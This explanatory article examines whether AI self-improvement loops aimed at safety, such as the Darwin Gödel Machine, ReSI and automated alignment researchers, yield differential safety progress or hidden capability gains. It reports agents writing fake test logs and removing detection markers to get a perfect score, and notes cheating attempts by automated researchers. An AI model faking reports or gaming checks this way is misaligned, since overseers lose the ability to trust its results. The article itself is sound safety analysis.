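# Safety-targeted self-improvement in AI: differential safety progress or disguised capability gain?

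## What safety-targeted self-improvement is and what differential progress means

In safety-targeted self-improvement, AI systems do much of the work of making AI systems safer. An automated loop proposes changes to an AI model, or to an agent (a model that acts in steps and uses tools), tests each change against a safety goal and keeps the useful ones. Researchers have mostly built such loops to raise capability, or what a system can do across tasks in general. Some now use safety goals instead, such as fewer false statements, more reliable tool use or firmer refusal of harmful requests.

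Supporters describe the result as differential progress, meaning that safety advances faster than capability. Others accept that capability will rise too and argue that automating safety work is still worthwhile. Critics hold that most of the gain is general competence labeled as safety progress, and that this gain speeds up recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems, making them better at the next round of improvement.

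### The improvement loop

The loop has five steps. A program, usually one that runs on a large language model, proposes a change to the system. It builds the changed version, runs it on a set of test tasks and computes a score. A rule then determines whether to keep that version, and the cycle starts again from one of the versions kept. The score and the rule determine whether this is a safety loop or a capability loop, and the other parts can be identical in both.

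The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, is an example of a capability loop. Its name refers to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original Gödel Machine adopts a change to itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward, taking into account every later self-modification. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so the DGM instead makes the change and measures whether the new version does better.

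The DGM starts with a single coding agent, made up of a foundation model and a scaffold. A foundation model is a large pretrained model on which developers build other systems. The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. The first scaffold was deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The DGM can rewrite the scaffold but does not change the model.

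Each iteration starts by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier versions. Versions with higher scores and fewer working offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every version has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test run, proposes one new feature, and then receives that proposal as an ordinary programming task on its own code. The child attempts 10 test tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, children that solve over 40% and rank among the archive's top two attempt another 140.

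A child agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. This mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. These figures are estimates because they come from subsets of up to 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from fairly mundane engineering changes: viewing a file by line instead of whole, editing by replacing a string, and making several attempts and having a model pick the best one.

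Zhang and colleagues also tested two stripped-down versions of the DGM, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications but never benefited from them, and gains tapered off early. The other kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, so a bad change hurt every later version.

The improvements also transferred to another model and another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet inside the final scaffold, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, against 19.0% with the starting scaffold. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, which was roughly double the starting agent's result. Optimizing for a narrow score can therefore produce a broader skill. This is useful when the aim is a better programmer, but it makes it harder for a developer to claim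 that a loop improved safety and little else.

Self-improvement loops differ in which parts of an agent they are allowed to change. Ren and colleagues represent an agent at time *t* as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and Σ for the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Edits to Σ are quick and usually easy to undo. Updates to θ take more time and computing power and change the model's behaviour everywhere it runs.

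Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, describe a safety loop that works on θ. Each round begins with automated attacks on the current model, and the attacks that succeed become raw material for training. The loop then searches over "recipes". A recipe fixes which attacks to train on, which training method to use, the settings, and the mix of new safety examples, older safety examples and general tasks. Cheap trials narrow the field before full-scale training. The score for a recipe is

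gain = ASR(current model) − ASR(model after training),

where ASR is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial requests that draw an unsafe answer. Lower is safer, so a positive gain is an improvement.

ReSI's rule for keeping updates is much stricter than the DGM's. Only the update with the largest gain is kept, and only if it also passes a capability check, which rejects a safety change when general abilities fall too far. In ReSI, the check covers instruction following and needless refusal of harmless requests. Zheng and colleagues set the limits relative to the initial model, not the previous round's model, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. If no recipe passes, the loop stops.

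### Bounded improvement and open-ended self-improvement

How worrying this is depends partly on whether the loop can change its own measure of success. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls a process bounded when it improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and no external evaluator stays fixed. The paper surveys 1,250 papers and classifies nearly all of them as bounded, typically with an automatic score and people who audit the outcome.

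The DGM counts as bounded under this definition because it cannot edit the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. It still has a recursive element. Modifying a coding agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at modifying itself. Zhang and colleagues state this as an assumption, and it has some support, since the version that never used its own improvements plateaued early.

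ReSI is less recursive. Zheng and colleagues call their framework recursive only "in a bounded, operational sense". The search procedure and the tests stay the same from round to round, and only the target model changes. Nothing in the design means that improving a model's refusals also improves its ability to design the next round. This difference is easy to miss because both systems are called recursive, but it matters for whether a safety loop feeds RSI.

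A few systems allow the measure itself to change. Chen and colleagues cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. In a safety loop, the working definition of "safe" could then drift along with the system, and a rising score would no longer show progress on the original goal. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) draws the boundary slightly differently, based on whether a change affects later update procedures. Many current systems retain their changes without altering those procedures.

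The term RSI has no settled definition. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of RSI and related ideas going back to the statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965. Two of the latest are from Jack Clark of Anthropic. His "maximalist" version requires an AI system that can design its own successor unaided, while his "prosaic" version requires only compounding productivity gains at AI laboratories. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 reserves the term for full automation of AI research and development, and notes that people still set the research priorities. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

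No publicly known system meets the strict definition of RSI, but under the looser one, AI companies have been gradually moving into RSI for some time. Experts disagree about how much the looser sense matters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where some saw the use of AI for AI research as the start of a feedback loop, while others compared it to the arrival of modern programming languages. The dispute over safety-targeted loops mostly concerns the looser sense, because it is about whether a given piece of work adds to the feedback, not whether it meets the strict definition.

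### Hallucination, tool-use hallucination and refusal

Hallucination is one of three safety targets that recur in the dispute. A model hallucinates when it confidently states something false or unsupported, for example by citing an article that does not exist. A developer can reduce hallucination by giving the model more knowledge or by getting it to admit what it does not know. These are rather different achievements, but a single accuracy score may not distinguish them.

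In tool-use hallucination, an agent claims to have run a tool, such as a suite of software tests, that it did not run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* gives an example from the company's joint work on the DGM, in which an agent wrote a fake log showing that the tests had run and passed. The log then became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent went on as though its code had passed. In a separate preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the DGM try to fix this failure.

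A model refuses when it declines a harmful request. Researchers usually measure this by attack success rate, but a model that declines every request scores a perfect zero and is useless. They therefore also track over-refusal, which is when a model declines harmless requests.

AlphaAlign, one of the training methods in ReSI's pool, builds this concern into its reward. For a harmful request, the reward is 1 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is not. For a harmless request, the reward is 1 only if the answer is safe and the model fully complies, so refusing even part of the request gets 0.

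### Differential progress

The idea behind "differential progress" predates all of these systems. Bostrom (2002), a philosopher writing about risks that could destroy humanity or permanently cut short its potential, argued that a watertight ban on a commercially valuable technology is close to impossible, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and, potentially, in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, he argued that defences against destructive nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers can build the weapons, and that vaccine development should be sped up while biological weapons development is slowed.

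*Differential progress*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, extends the proposal from technology to any progress that lowers or raises risk.

Two features of Bostrom's account matter for AI. First, it is comparative. He regarded developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except for work by countries "we identify as responsible", where a general advance could widen a useful lead. Second, it involves delaying some technologies as well as accelerating others, and a safety-targeted loop by itself delays nothing. Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help with other risks, while counting a badly designed one as a way for humanity to end, so he did not set AI safety against AI capability in this passage.

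The claim that an improvement loop advanced safety relative to capability can mean at least three things. Let ΔS be the change in a safety score (higher is safer) and ΔC the change in general capability.

On the steady-capability reading, differential progress means that the safety score rises while capability holds steady (ΔS > 0 and ΔC ≈ 0). A developer can test this on one system in an afternoon. A capability check like ReSI's covers part of that test, but a check that only looks for losses will not detect a capability gain.

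On the **above-trend reading**, progress is differential if safety rises by more than general capability growth would predict: ΔS > β × ΔC, where β is the safety improvement that has usually come with one unit of capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that false test reports have tended to fall by 4 percentage points for every 10-point rise in general test scores. A new agent scores 10 points higher on the general tests, and its false reports fall by 15 points. Eleven of those 15 points are beyond the trend, so the agent passes on this reading, although it fails on the steady-capability reading. If its false reports had fallen by only 4 points, the safety gain would have been a by-product of capability, and presenting it as safety progress would be what critics call safetywashing.

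On the **head-start reading**, a change counts as differential progress if it widens the gap in time between safeguards and dangerous capabilities. The gap is the date of a dangerous capability milestone minus the date when an adequate safeguard is ready. This reading is the closest of the three to what Bostrom had in mind, and by far the hardest to measure.

The readings can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a hypothetical agent falsely reports its test results in 20% of runs, and a safety loop cuts this to 5% without changing its coding score. Suppose also that the dangerous milestone is an agent that can do a month of AI research unaided, and that the safeguard is a reliable way to check such an agent's work.

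| Invented figures | Without the safety loop | With the safety loop |
|---|---|---|
| False test reports | 20% of runs | 5% of runs |
| Coding tasks solved | 50% | 50% |
| Safeguard ready | month 18 | month 15 |
| Dangerous milestone reached | month 24 | month 14 |
| Head start for safety | 6 months | −1 month |

The change clearly counts as differential progress under the steady-capability reading, and it also counts under the above-trend reading. It doesn't count under the head-start reading, because a six-month lead became a one-month lag even though the safeguard arrived three months sooner.

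The agent's own test results would not show this. The milestone might move because the laboratory now trusts the agent's reports and lets it run far more experiments unattended, or because another team takes the published loop and replaces the safety score with a coding score. A capability check compares two versions of one system under test conditions, so it does not measure what people later do with the system or the loop.

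The opposite case is just as possible. If the loop also raised the coding score to 60%, but brought the safeguard forward to month 10 and the milestone only to month 20, the head start would grow from six months to ten. This would be differential progress in Bostrom's sense, even though it would fail the steady-capability reading.

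## The case that self-improvement can be aimed at safety

An improvement loop raises whatever its score measures. The DGM's score measured coding, so the DGM produced better coding agents. Several researchers who build such loops argue that a safety score would produce safer systems in the same way. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues write that self-improvement could in principle "be directed toward enhancing safety and interpretability" (how well people can understand a system's inner workings). Sakana AI describes this as a possible "novel pathway to enhance AI safety".

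The builders also justify their work by arguing that their experiments were contained, that the work alerts others to what is coming, and that it produced measured benefits. Good containment means that an experiment was safe to run, and raising awareness may be a reason to publish it, but neither implies that safety advanced relative to capability. To establish that, researchers must be able to steer the loop toward safety and must measure a benefit.

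### Steering the loop toward safety

Zhang and colleagues say the DGM might discover better internal safeguards or modify itself to be more transparent, but only if the evaluation criteria include the desired properties. They also warn that a system that rewrites itself may not keep the safety rules it started with. One remedy they suggest exploring is a part that the system cannot modify and that can halt the rest.

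The researchers' evidence is a preliminary experiment on tool-use hallucination. In 150 iterations, the DGM produced one agent that partly fixed the problem, scoring 1.67 out of 2. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers the researchers used to detect fake tool use. This is objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without solving the underlying problem. The experiment suggests that a self-improvement loop can make progress on a safety goal, but a rule that kept only the top scorer would have selected the agent that cheated.

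Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended the DGM so that it can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. They ran no experiment on a safety goal, but their results bear on whether these loops work outside coding. One task was to predict whether machine learning conferences had accepted a paper. On test papers, the original DGM had a median score of 0. A version the researchers adapted to the task by hand reached 0.59, and the new system reached 0.71 without manual adaptation. Part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the starting agent failed to do.

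The new system learned to match human decisions, including any biases in them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop will optimize for a flawed benchmark as faithfully as for a good one, and that safety increasingly depends on the quality of the evaluation. Aiming loops at safety therefore depends on people being able to write good tests of safety, which is itself a hard problem.

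ReSI is the most direct attempt of the three. Developers update their models often, and safety training for one version does not necessarily carry over to the next. Attackers also keep finding new methods. Zheng and colleagues argue that safety "could likewise advance through successive rounds of evaluation and update", as capability does in recursive self-improvement. They report that the average success rate of an attack method not used in training fell from 86% to 31% across four models. They have less evidence that successive rounds help, because the loop accepted between one and three updates per model before it ran out of candidates that passed its checks.

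### Containment and awareness

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM experiments in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can affect. They set strict time limits, restricted network access and confined the changes to the agent's own code. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents. They also kept a record of every change, which, according to Sakana AI, allowed them to quickly catch the cheating in the hallucination experiment.

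The *Hyperagents* experiments used similar precautions. The researchers also hid the final test tasks from the agents and released their logs for others to audit. In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system chose parents or evaluated offspring. Zhang and colleagues say that keeping these parts fixed helps safety, but they call letting agents modify them a promising direction. In a preliminary experiment, they already let agents change how parents were chosen.

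Both papers limit this argument. The DGM paper says that the work was "never unsafe" but that scaled-up versions could be. *Hyperagents* says that its safeguards may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable. The argument from containment therefore weakens as the method improves. It also covers only the original experiments, and both teams published their code, so others could run it without the same safeguards.

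The DGM paper includes its safety discussion to "raise awareness about the emerging prospect of self-improving AI systems", and *Hyperagents* aims to encourage broader engagement with the issue. Neither paper offers evidence that it has had this effect, or that any such effect outweighs the help it gives to people building more capable self-improvement loops. The DGM paper's ethics statement says that the benefits of the research, including better methods for controlled, auditable self-improvement, outweigh the risks, but this is a judgment rather than a measured result.

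Both papers also argue that automating AI development, if done safely, would let society enjoy the benefits of AI much sooner. This is an argument for faster AI progress overall and has little to do with differential progress.

### Automated alignment researchers

The strongest evidence of a measured benefit comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They tested automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose and test training methods to reduce an alignment failure. An alignment failure is model behaviour that the model's developers or users do not want, such as deceiving them.

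The study followed an earlier Anthropic project in which nine AARs worked in parallel on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says the AARs closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and a model trained on correct answers in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. To explain the project's motive, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that "today's alignment progress is bottlenecked by human researchers", with more promising directions than researchers to pursue them.

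Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal
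- concealing uncertainty

For each failure they chose a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. Five AARs built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, then worked on the failure in parallel. Each one repeated the same cycle:

1. It reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, then chooses a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so that it cannot invent a rationale afterwards.
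3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves or rejects it.
4. An approved method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

This continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising.

The monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. Without the ban on copying, an AAR could have trained the small model to imitate Opus 4.8. That would not help a developer whose most capable model is the one that needs fixing.

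The score is the share of the remaining safety gap that a method closes. For each benchmark *b*, with a perfect score of 1,

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its gap to 1.0. Each failure was measured on three to five benchmarks, and the AARs tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

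Two further tests checked whether the gains were real. One was a held-out benchmark, which covered the same kind of failure in different material and was not used in the improvement loop. The other was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the target over several turns, and a model then judges the target's worst behaviour. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit, so Petri was the more independent test of those methods.

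### What the AARs achieved

The AARs improved the scores on all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. For all ten, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. In the Petri audits, the chosen method did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length.

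The methods also worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues used each chosen method to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original, and the gains on the held-out benchmark persisted. In a separate experiment, 12 AARs spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another 12 on a 72-billion-parameter one. Both groups reduced all ten failures together, this time using Petri itself as the score.

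The breadth of the tests mattered. When Chen and colleagues had AARs optimize for a single benchmark, the result did not generalize. This supports the condition about evaluation criteria in the DGM paper and makes it more demanding, because one test of a safety property may not be enough to steer a self-improvement loop toward that property.

The AARs' winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap. The small model would state a fact correctly when asked neutrally, then contradict it under pressure, so the method trained it to give the same correct answer under pressure. It also used pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. Training changed only some of the model's components, to preserve its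 factual knowledge.

This is close to what a supporter of differential progress would hope for, because the model became more honest about what it already knew. But the idea was not new. The best human proposal for deception had the same core mechanism, and across the study the AARs mostly converged on techniques already favoured in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The AARs contributed mainly by trying many variations of known methods quickly.

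### What happened to capability

The AARs' methods also had to pass a capability check on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these three benchmarks fell entirely below the original model's.

General knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten reported methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven, although the method for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Instruction following fell for all ten, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed because the check has too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

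This result is fairly favourable evidence for differential progress. If the safety gains were a by-product of general competence, instruction following should have improved too, but it got worse. The trained models look safer and, if anything, slightly less capable. However, the three benchmarks leave out most of what models can do, including coding and acting as agents.

### Training a stronger model

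In a more ambitious test, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

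Anthropic presents this as a step toward having Claude align its own stronger successors. Three features of the test limit what the result shows. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the early Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing for the Petri audit that produced the 65% score, whereas Petri was an independent test in the main experiments. And the audit covered only the ten failures, so matching the released model on it does not mean matching its overall alignment.

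### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, which the team implemented and scored in the same way. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the best AAR method beat the best human idea. The AARs took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

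The AARs had a large advantage because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. An AAR team made roughly 150 scored attempts in at most 48 hours. At that pace, 6.4 hours is enough for about 20 attempts, while each human idea got one. For this reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The AAR figure is also the best of those 150 or so noisy scores, which makes it too high. If, for illustration, all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, luck alone would put the top score about 8 points above the true value. The held-out benchmark and the audits make it unlikely that luck explains the whole improvement, but they don't correct the size of the lead over the humans.

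The size of the AARs' advantage also depends heavily on which human result they are compared with. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AARs closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. The AARs' figure is their final result averaged over several runs, while the human figure is the average across six researchers' proposals. The AARs' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

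A different experiment is better evidence on whether the AARs needed human guidance. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs in which the AARs chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, which shows that a researcher's suggestion at the start added little. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had access to the same human-written literature.

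Chen and colleagues conclude that the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AARs search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. An AAR costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

### Why this work might be comparatively safe to automate

Chen and colleagues give three reasons for starting with failures like these. Public benchmarks already exist for many of them, so researchers can measure success. Progress is slow because people have to propose each method, run the experiment and check the result. And the work is "comparatively safe to automate".

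The third reason is a reply to Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that when research is hard to supervise, people who have to judge an AI system's work by reading it may miss its errors and come to trust an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues respond that in their study, benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works, so an AAR with a bad idea, or a misleading argument for one, gets a low score.

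*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version, makes the stronger claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides. The later wording is more accurate. AI models grade some of the benchmarks, and people choose all of them, so human judgment still matters in deciding what to measure. The researchers also found and excluded a few attempts to cheat.

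The argument is therefore good for known failures with good tests, and weaker for other failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have benchmarks, which leaves AARs with nothing to optimize. They did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Anthropic says automating alignment research matters because it could let safety "keep pace" as AI begins to build itself. The AARs could try so many ideas because each took only half an hour to train, but more serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

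## The case for automating safety work even if capability also gains

Some researchers defend automating safety work even if it also increases capability. They expect AI systems to speed up AI development whatever safety researchers do, and safety work that stays at human speed to fall behind. They would therefore accept some extra capability to make safety research much faster.

### Two feedback loops

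In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, more capable AI systems help make AI even more capable. In the safety loop, people who have safe access to capable systems use them to get better at handling the next ones. Carlsmith's worst case is a capability loop that runs at AI speed while safety research still depends on "slow, scarce humans".

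Suppose that making each new generation of AI safe takes 60 researcher-years, and a laboratory has 20 safety researchers. They can keep up if a new generation arrives every three years. If AI labour cuts that interval to one year, the laboratory has to triple its safety output, wait two extra years each time, or release systems it has not made safe. There are too few experts to triple output quickly by hiring, so the realistic choice is between using AI labour for safety work and waiting.

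The argument therefore assumes that safety takes a lot of work and that a long wait is unlikely. Carlsmith accepts that either assumption could be wrong. The problem might be easy, progress might be slow, or governments might agree on a long pause. He thinks it unwise to count on any of these.

Carlsmith's target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), alignment researcher Jan Leike's (2022) term for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building this is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself qualify. If people could build a safe superintelligence without AI help, they could also build an alignment MVP and then use its help. He adds that AI developers already plan this way for capability, since they expect to automate capability research first and let the automated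 researchers go further.

A laboratory can only automate research safely if it can tell good work from bad. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that experiments or mathematics can check. Chen and colleagues' ten alignment failures are an easy case, because a score measured progress on each one. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, such as judging whether an overall safety strategy makes sense, which people can check only by thinking and arguing. His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest.

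Capability researchers need many of the same checking methods. Carlsmith finds this partly reassuring, because companies have a strong commercial reason to develop them. But it also weakens the case for safety researchers doing that part of the work, since companies would probably pay for it anyway.

### Bringing safety work forward

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny propose a goal closer to differential progress. They consider a laboratory that has little time and hands nearly all its safety work to AI systems. Those systems would build safer successors, manage risks from rival projects and make the main strategic decisions.

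Greenblatt and Stastny want AI systems to become able to fully automate safety work earlier, relative to when AI reaches more dangerous milestones. They would prefer not to bring those milestones forward at all, but they write that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable".

This is differential progress on the head-start reading. If a project brings safety automation forward by *a* months and a dangerous milestone forward by *b* months, then

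change in head start = a − b.

With *a* = 6 and *b* = 2, safety gains four months, but with *a* = 4 and *b* = 4, it gains nothing and the danger arrives four months sooner. Even the first project leaves two months less for legislation and other work that moves at human speed.

The main benefit of a larger *a* is that a laboratory could hand safety work to AI systems that are weaker in other ways. Greenblatt and Stastny are particularly concerned about reasoning that people can't see, which would make a misaligned system harder to detect. An earlier handover would also give those systems more time to work before other risks arrive.

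The proposal focuses on skills that safety work needs and companies may neglect, such as research on messy conceptual questions and good judgment where feedback is poor. Greenblatt and Stastny are much less keen on making AI more useful in general, because success "would clearly accelerate AI progress". They also expect companies to have commercial reasons to solve many alignment problems, including getting AI to follow instructions on short tasks that are easy to check.

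By this standard, some safety-targeted loops are poor candidates. A company that sells coding agents already wants them to stop faking test results, so a loop that fixes this may only speed up a fix the company would have made soon anyway. A loop that made AI better at finding flaws in safety arguments would be a stronger candidate, although it would be much harder to score.

Greenblatt and Stastny guess that AI systems with a good start and a lead of about a month over outside dangers would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks. Their analysis mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. They also say that a rushed handover "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be far better.

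### Better reasoning as a safety goal

Abram Demski goes further in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an early 2025 essay. He argues that safety researchers should consider working on some of what most people would call capabilities, because bad AI reasoning is itself a major danger.

"Slop" here means AI output that looks right but is not. Demski worries about a scenario, taken from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in which a laboratory asks an early AI system how to align a superintelligence and gets a convincing but wrong answer. Nobody spots the error, the laboratory builds the superintelligence, and the result can be disastrous even without scheming.

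Demski therefore wants AI systems to consistently apply what they know, correct their mistakes instead of defending them, and recognize the limits of their knowledge. Recognizing those limits would also reduce hallucination.

Demski argues that slop slows capability research less than safety research, because developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model better at a task and discard those that don't. A flaw in a safety plan may take months or years to appear. An unreliable AI system could therefore be good enough to advance capability while still misleading safety researchers.

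Demski expects better reasoning to speed up both safety and capability, and he does not claim it would help safety more. He thinks it is too simple to put the two on one scale and maximize the difference. He compares the AI industry to a reckless teenager who is likely to run off a cliff, and better reasoning to magic shoes that would make the teenager faster but also more alert and a little wiser. He thinks the shoes may be worth giving if the teenager is going to run anyway.

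Commenters on the essay challenged this. One read the proposal as a trade that brings useful safety abilities three days sooner and dangerous ones one day sooner. Another put the ratio at one to one because, in their view, both depend on the same underlying ability. That commenter added that developers will have to improve AI reasoning at some point on the way to superintelligence, so safety researchers could leave it to them and work on something else.

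Later events give that last point some support. Demski complained that models such as Claude 3.5 and o1 wrote plausible but flawed proofs. By November 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) described AI as succeeding at mathematical challenges. This improvement did not depend on safety researchers making it their priority. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, and Demski worries most about questions where a wrong answer can go unnoticed for a long time.

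His argument also depends on how laboratories behave. He concedes that if they would carry on even when their own AI told them it was unsafe, sharing almost any insight that raises capability would be a bad idea.

### How the laboratories justify their own work

AI companies make some of the same arguments, but competition plays a larger part in theirs.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. It doesn't claim that safety is advancing faster than capability, and it says it is least certain about what would happen to alignment under full RSI. Models might find new solutions, or small misalignments might compound from one generation to the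 next.

Anthropic's case for continuing rests mainly on what its competitors would do. It thinks that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that if only the careful developers slowed down, the least cautious could catch up and leave everyone less safe.

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. This would require several countries to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The company says that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mostly change which company leads.

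This is weaker than the call for a global pause that some headlines described. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, also points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. That gives it a commercial reason to keep going but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Anthropic also cites its earlier AAR project, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as evidence that Claude is getting better at proposing its own experiments. The project was safety research, but Anthropic treats it here as a sign of progress toward AI that can do AI research. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

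OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes more in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the early AI assistants. Another is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible because developers had built models that reason in writing. He also warns that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

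Pachocki gives two reasons for moving quickly. He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models fast is the need for defence, because powerful, aligned AI could secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. He also says that OpenAI directs its research toward RSI because it sees this as the only way to remain at the frontier. This second reason concerns OpenAI's position, and it is a public safety reason only if having OpenAI at the frontier makes the world safer, which has to be argued separately.

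He thinks the current path leads to RSI, but that people can stop it. He says that people must make "a conscious choice", and he recommends both steering automated research toward safety and coordinating to slow development where necessary. He also writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is a stronger offer than Anthropic's because it doesn't depend on other companies. But he gives no threshold for withholding scaling, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is keeping its word.

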